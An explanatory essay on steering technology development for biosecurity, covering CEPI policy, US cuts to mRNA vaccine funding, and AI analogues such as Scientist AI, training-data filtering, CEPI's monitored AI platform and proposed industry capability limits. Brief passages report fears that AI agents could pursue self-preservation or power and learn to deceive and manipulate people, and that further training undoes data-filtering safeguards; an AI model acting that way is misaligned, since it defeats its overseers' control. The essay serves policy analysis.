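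In the strategy, CEPI commits to assessing biosafety and biosecurity risks before it makes an award and monitoring them afterwards. It wants other funders to do the same, and was a founding signatory of the Bio Funders Compact, a set of shared commitments that it launched with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit. The strategy doesn't rank vaccine platforms by misuse risk or propose choosing between them on that basis. Its stated focus is the accidental release or misuse of pathogens connected with the research CEPI funds. Sandbrink's worry is broader and extends to skills and findings from work on harmless viruses.

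CEPI does see platforms as an opportunity to improve biosecurity, because one improvement to a platform's safety or security would carry over to every vaccine that uses it. In the terms of the 2022 proposal, CEPI is looking for safety technologies rather than substitutes. It also insists that biosecurity must not conflict with its goal of having a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. A rule excluding the fastest platform in an emergency would clearly conflict with that goal, but using biosecurity only as a tiebreaker between platforms might not.

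### The American retreat from mRNA

The largest recent attempt by a public funder to steer vaccine platforms was a move away from mRNA. On 5 August 2025, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) announced that it would wind down mRNA vaccine development at the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), its agency for medical emergencies. The decision affected 22 projects worth nearly $500 million. HHS ended some contracts, removed the mRNA work from others and rejected proposals from companies including Pfizer and Sanofi. It let a few late-stage contracts finish, including one with Arcturus, a maker of self-amplifying RNA vaccines, but said BARDA would start no new mRNA projects.

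Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, gave as his reasons that mRNA vaccines "fail to protect effectively against upper respiratory infections" and that the money would go to safer platforms that keep working as viruses mutate. Protection against infection does fade, but the hospitalisation and death figures in the *Lancet* review contradict his broader claim.

HHS named whole-virus vaccines as an example of what it would favour instead. In May 2025, HHS (2025) had announced Generation Gold Standard, a programme to develop vaccines from chemically inactivated whole viruses. BARDA was to supply the programme's $500 million budget, according to Pharmaceutical Technology, so this commitment was about as large as the one the agency later cancelled.

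Misuse risk seems to have played no part. HHS did not mention it in the August announcement, where "safer" means safer for the people who receive the vaccine. It is also unclear whether the change lowers misuse risk. Makers of inactivated vaccines don't need to engineer a virus, but they have to grow the pathogen before they kill it, and Lee notes that for the most dangerous agents this usually requires high-containment laboratories. When biosecurity did come up, critics used it to argue against the government. KFF Health News' *In Axing mRNA Contract, Trump Delivers Another Blow to US Biosecurity* reported that former officials objected to the cancellation of an earlier Moderna contract because they were concerned about losing a defence against outbreaks, not about the relative risks of vector research.

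As of late 2026, BARDA appears not to have resumed new mRNA vaccine projects. Moderna's chief executive said in January that the company did not plan to invest in new late-stage vaccine trials, and blamed growing opposition to immunisation among American officials, according to Undark's *Under Trump, mRNA Skepticism Threatens a Promising Technology* (2026). The Food and Drug Administration refused to review Moderna's flu vaccine, but reversed itself a week later after an outcry and later approved the vaccine.

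### Can public funders change the timing?

The history of mRNA research suggests that funders can both slow a technology down and speed it up. Katalin Karikó, a biochemist at the University of Pennsylvania, spent much of the 1990s failing to win grants for mRNA research. In 2005 she and her colleague Drew Weissman showed that a chemical change to RNA could stop it from provoking inflammation. In 2013 the US military's research agency, DARPA, awarded Moderna up to $25 million, and in 2020 governments spent far more. It's hard to know how much sooner the vaccines would have arrived with better funding, because scientists also had to solve technical problems, including how to get the fragile molecule into cells.

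The American cuts are a harsher test. In May 2025, before the BARDA wind-down, HHS cancelled a $766 million contract with Moderna, mainly for bird flu vaccines. CEPI later gave the company $54 million to continue the bird flu work, about 7% of the lost sum. Private investors are unlikely to supply the rest, because bird flu vaccines have no market until a pandemic begins, an obstacle KFF Health News also described. Weissman told Undark that the help from companies was "very minor" overall. Seasonal flu vaccines, by contrast, have paying customers every winter, and Moderna's vaccine reached the American market despite the government's hostility.

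Public funders probably have the most influence over timing where a vaccine has few paying customers. This is true of Ebola vaccines, whose developers rely on viral vectors. That supports the proposal by Sandbrink and his colleagues, since substituting mRNA vaccines for Ebola might reduce vector work.

With these cuts, a single government seems to have set back pandemic mRNA vaccines in its own country. That also complicates Anders Sandberg's view that one funder can speed up a technology but nearly everyone has to agree to delay it. Work continues elsewhere, though. India has invited proposals for mRNA bird flu vaccines, and Britain has pledged £129 million over ten years to support research by BioNTech, Pfizer's partner on its COVID-19 vaccine. Weissman said that China now "far outspends the U.S." on mRNA. So some of the work may move abroad rather than be delayed, and nobody has yet measured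 how much later any vaccine will be.

After the 2022 proposal, American officials moved hundreds of millions of dollars away from mRNA vaccines, the platform that Sandbrink and Koblentz consider less open to misuse, apparently without considering misuse. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to carry out the proposal. A tiebreaker between similar grant applications would be far too weak to offset a decision of that size, and a funder that adopted a strong preference for mRNA might have to abandon it after the next change of government.

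## Applying the substitution argument to AI

In the abstract of their original paper, Jonas Sandbrink and his colleagues write that differential technology development may be "particularly promising" in synthetic biology and AI. They dropped that phrase from the 2024 version but kept both examples. Neither abstract gives an AI counterpart to the vaccine case.

Anders Sandberg's chapter is more detailed but recommends a different kind of technology. Sandberg argues that disaster is likely if powerful AI arrives before anyone knows how to make it safe, so alignment research should advance faster than capabilities research. Alignment means designing an AI so that its own aims are safe, or at least not hostile to people. He prefers this to confining the AI because many of its most valuable uses would put it among people, as with self-driving cars, whereas a factory can keep people away from an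 industrial robot.

An mRNA vaccine is a substitute, whereas alignment is a safety technology because it changes the AI itself. A good substitute lets people stop using the risky technology, but a safety technology has to keep working on every new version as the risky technology improves. Sandberg doesn't propose a substitute for powerful AI, and he thinks people want powerful AI too much to give it up.

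He also warns that differential technology development is less likely to work for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are hard to predict and usually both good and bad. AI is an obvious example. A vaccine has one main benefit, so we can compare two vaccines by how well they protect people. An AI model might draft contracts, write software and answer questions about virology, and a proposed substitute could match it at the first two tasks but fail at the third. So a claim that a substitute offers "the same benefit" means little unless it specifies the use.

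Some foresight is still possible despite this warning. Sandberg thinks people could predict that language models would enable new scams just by imagining better versions of existing language software. But the warning does suggest looking for substitutes for particular uses of AI rather than for AI as a whole.

A less dual-use substitute in AI would have to meet the same tests as mRNA vaccines. It must give its users the same benefit, developing it must produce less know-how or capability that could be used for harm, and someone must be able to shift investment towards it.

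### An AI that answers questions but does not act

One candidate substitute is Scientist AI, which Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. It is an alternative to the agents AI companies are building, which plan and act on their own across many tasks. Bengio and his colleagues fear that agents more capable than people could come to pursue self-preservation or power. Scientist AI would have one part that generates theories to explain data and another that uses those theories to answer questions, with a probability attached to each answer. A medical researcher could ask how likely a compound is to slow a disease, and would then decide what to do.

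Bengio and colleagues argue from the precautionary principle, and note that people have already applied it to dual-use research in biology. They do not present Scientist AI as differential technology development, so it resembles the vaccine case only in structure.

Scientist AI has three proposed uses, and only one is clearly substitution. If it helped researchers, it would replace an agent doing the same job. If it checked an agent's proposed actions and blocked the dangerous ones, it would be a safety technology. It might also help people build superintelligent AI more safely, but this use is harder to classify because it would advance the technology whose risks motivated the proposal.

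Whether a Scientist AI offers the same benefit as an agent depends on the user. It could suggest a good experiment, but a person or another machine would have to run it. That may be enough for a scientist, but not for a company that wants an agent to finish a job unsupervised. For that company, a Scientist AI is a much worse substitute than an mRNA vaccine is for someone who would otherwise get a viral-vector one.

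Research on Scientist AI would also have to be less useful than research on agents to someone building a dangerous agent. Bengio and colleagues describe several ways to stop a Scientist AI from becoming an agent by itself. For example, it could make its predictions as if it did not exist, so that it gains nothing by influencing events. But these measures would not stop a person from building an agent out of it. A simple program could repeatedly ask it which action would most probably lead to some goal and carry out the answer. Designing an experiment also involves using predictions to choose an action, so it would be hard to block this use without losing the ability to design experiments. Research on Scientist AI probably transfers less to dangerous agents than research on agents does, but the gap looks narrower than the one between fat particles and engineered viruses.

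Investment is another weak point in applying the argument to AI. Sandberg observes that research solves problems most reliably when it improves an existing technical core, while entirely new tools may arrive too late or remain too specialised to spread. mRNA vaccines were already in use when Sandbrink and his colleagues recommended them, whereas Scientist AI was a research plan when Bengio and colleagues published it. A single funder could pay for the research but could not make customers prefer the result.

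### Models that never learn the hazardous material

A second candidate is an ordinary AI model whose developers leave hazardous biology out of its training data. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of model. Large language models learn mostly from text and could make existing knowledge available to more people. Biological design tools learn from biological data and help to design proteins or other biological parts, so they could extend what experts can do. The distinction resembles the two worries about viral-vector research, because language models could give more people a skill and design tools could produce new findings.

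Researchers have tested filtering training data for both language models and protein design tools. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch on text screened for hazardous biology. They flagged suspicious documents with a keyword list and, in some versions, used a small classifier to choose which flagged documents to keep. Screening took less than 1% of the computing used in training. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and word fragments instead of whole documents. Their models were too small to show dangerous abilities, so they filtered out medical content as a stand-in for hazardous material. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained design tools without viral proteins.

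| Study | Size of models, in parameters | Effect on the removed subject | Effect on other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | No better than chance on the harder of two tests | No loss observed |
| Rathi and Radford | 61 million to 1.8 billion | Largest model equivalent to an unfiltered one trained with 1/7,000 of the computing | No noticeable loss on exam questions |
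| Maiwald and colleagues | 8 million to 3 billion | 36% of the usual improvement from a larger model | 99% of the usual improvement |

The last row concerns predictions of how mutations affect a protein. The 36% is uncertain (the plausible range is 13% to 60%), and the effect varied a lot between viruses. In both studies that compared model sizes, filtering had more effect on larger models, which is encouraging because developers keep making models larger.

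For most people, such as lawyers, a model with virology filtered out of its training data is about as good as an unfiltered one. It is less useful to vaccine developers, because the antigens they design are often viral proteins, and a protein model trained without viral proteins is worst at that work. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues, 2023) points out that accurate predictions speed up the development of both vaccines and pathogens. mRNA vaccines largely avoid this problem because their developers never needed to know how a viral carrier might escape immunity, whereas filtering removes knowledge that some users need.

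The test that O'Brien and colleagues used has "Viral Vector Research" as one of its six categories. Its designers evidently also see vector knowledge as a sign of hazardous knowledge, although the category doesn't show how much vector knowledge transfers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company that controls access to its model could filter it for everyone and let trusted users connect it to a separate database of the missing knowledge, so that legitimate users keep the benefit.

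The main objection to filtering is that once developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can train it further. The models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on hazardous text, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. But they could still use hazardous information supplied with a question, and no defence in the study withstood further training combined with supplied information. Maiwald and colleagues found that modest further training restored most of what their protein models had lost. Filtering a published model therefore somewhat delays people who lack the skill or data to retrain it, but does little to delay experts. Keeping the weights private gives stronger protection but somewhat limits open science.

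Some developers have already shifted their investment toward models trained on filtered data. Maiwald and colleagues note that the makers of Evo 2 and ESM3-open, two prominent biological models, excluded many viruses from the training data. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* (Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) includes removing information from models among its priorities for biosecurity. But design tools are cheap to make, and many small laboratories around the world build them. Moulange and colleagues estimated that training one popular protein model cost about $10,000, compared with a reported $63 million for the language model GPT-4. Even if one developer is easy to persuade to filter its data, persuading all of them may be nearly impossible.

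All three experiments use filtering as a safeguard, and the comparison with vaccine platforms is again structural. One could call filtering a safety technology because it changes how developers make a model, but for a user choosing between two finished models, the filtered one is a substitute for the other.

### The tools that design the safer vaccine

A funder that chooses mRNA to avoid spreading dangerous know-how could bring back some of the risk through the software that designs the vaccine. CEPI, the vaccine funder, is building an AI platform to help it produce vaccines within 100 days of a new threat. Carter and Olsen's *Biosecurity-by-Design for CEPI’s Pandemic Preparedness Engine* describes the platform, which will combine data and tools for everything from tracking pathogens to designing vaccines and applying for approval. The platform will include agents that plan and carry out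 multi-step tasks. Carter and Olsen acknowledge that malicious users could do serious harm with it.

This risk doesn't depend on which platform delivers the finished vaccine. A tool that predicts how the immune system will respond to a viral protein is useful for both mRNA and viral-vector vaccines, and could be misused in either case. CEPI also wants the abilities that the two AI substitutes would lack, since its system must take actions as well as answer questions, and must draw on knowledge of viruses.

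To manage access, CEPI plans to sort data and tools into tiers by dual-use risk and to check users more strictly before they reach the higher tiers. People who need the full system will also have to sign legal agreements. CEPI may also add an AI agent that monitors the system for signs of misuse. CEPI is working with RAND, an American research organisation, to identify how people might misuse the platform, and with the philanthropy Sentinel Bio on the safeguards.

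Deciding whom to trust will be difficult. A scientist at a little-known laboratory in a poor country may need the system most during an outbreak and find it hardest to prove their credentials. Participants at a workshop in Nairobi in March 2026 asked that these decisions take local context into account and that oversight be representative and transparent. Technical development has only just begun, so nobody can yet say whether the controls will exclude malicious users without also excluding these scientists.

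### Research that helps both sides, and substitutes that lose

Safety research can make AI more capable as well as safer. A model that reliably does what people want is a better product, and the same stage of training can teach a model to write code and to be honest. Critics could reasonably say that funding alignment research speeds up AI development.

In differential technology development, relative timing matters more than speed. Suppose that dangerous AI would arrive in eight years and reliable safety methods in ten, leaving two years of exposure. A research programme that brings safety forward by three years and dangerous AI by one closes the gap. If it brings safety forward by two years and dangerous AI by three, the gap grows to three years. Funders could therefore favour the alignment projects that add least to capabilities, perhaps as a tiebreaker, as Sandbrink suggested for biology.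 But they would have to guess how much each project would shift the two dates, and researchers have an incentive to guess in their own favour.

Competition is a harder problem. COVID-19 mRNA vaccines won buyers on their merits. A filtered language model might do the same, because it costs little and most customers would notice no difference. Customers who want work done for them would choose agents over a Scientist AI. Its best chance may be as a guardrail that companies could sell together with agents. Sandberg expects differential technology development to fail when people see the situation as zero-sum, and AI developers who believe that second place is worthless are in roughly that position. Those developers would need a rule that also binds their rivals.

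### Agreed limits on capability

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The proposal amounts to the delaying half of differential technology development, since it would delay capabilities until safety catches up.

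Shared limits would keep cautious companies from falling behind, and OpenAI says that pausing training of its most capable models in September had "a real competitive cost". But Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

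Companies would also need a common measure. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a post in which Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A score of ten means that, on average, the model's prediction of the next word or word fragment is as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely ones. The logarithm of perplexity is the "loss" that developers try to reduce in the first stage of training. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures even though they would help competitors see where the company stood.

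Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), where he published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to collaborate on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool but warned that it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. He also noted that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which models learn from rewards to do tasks such as solving science problems and writing code.

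A company that had reached the limit could therefore keep improving its models through reinforcement learning, which Bengio and colleagues see as one way that AI could learn to deceive and manipulate people. A limit based on loss alone might favour the riskier of two methods, the opposite of what Sandbrink and colleagues wanted for vaccines.
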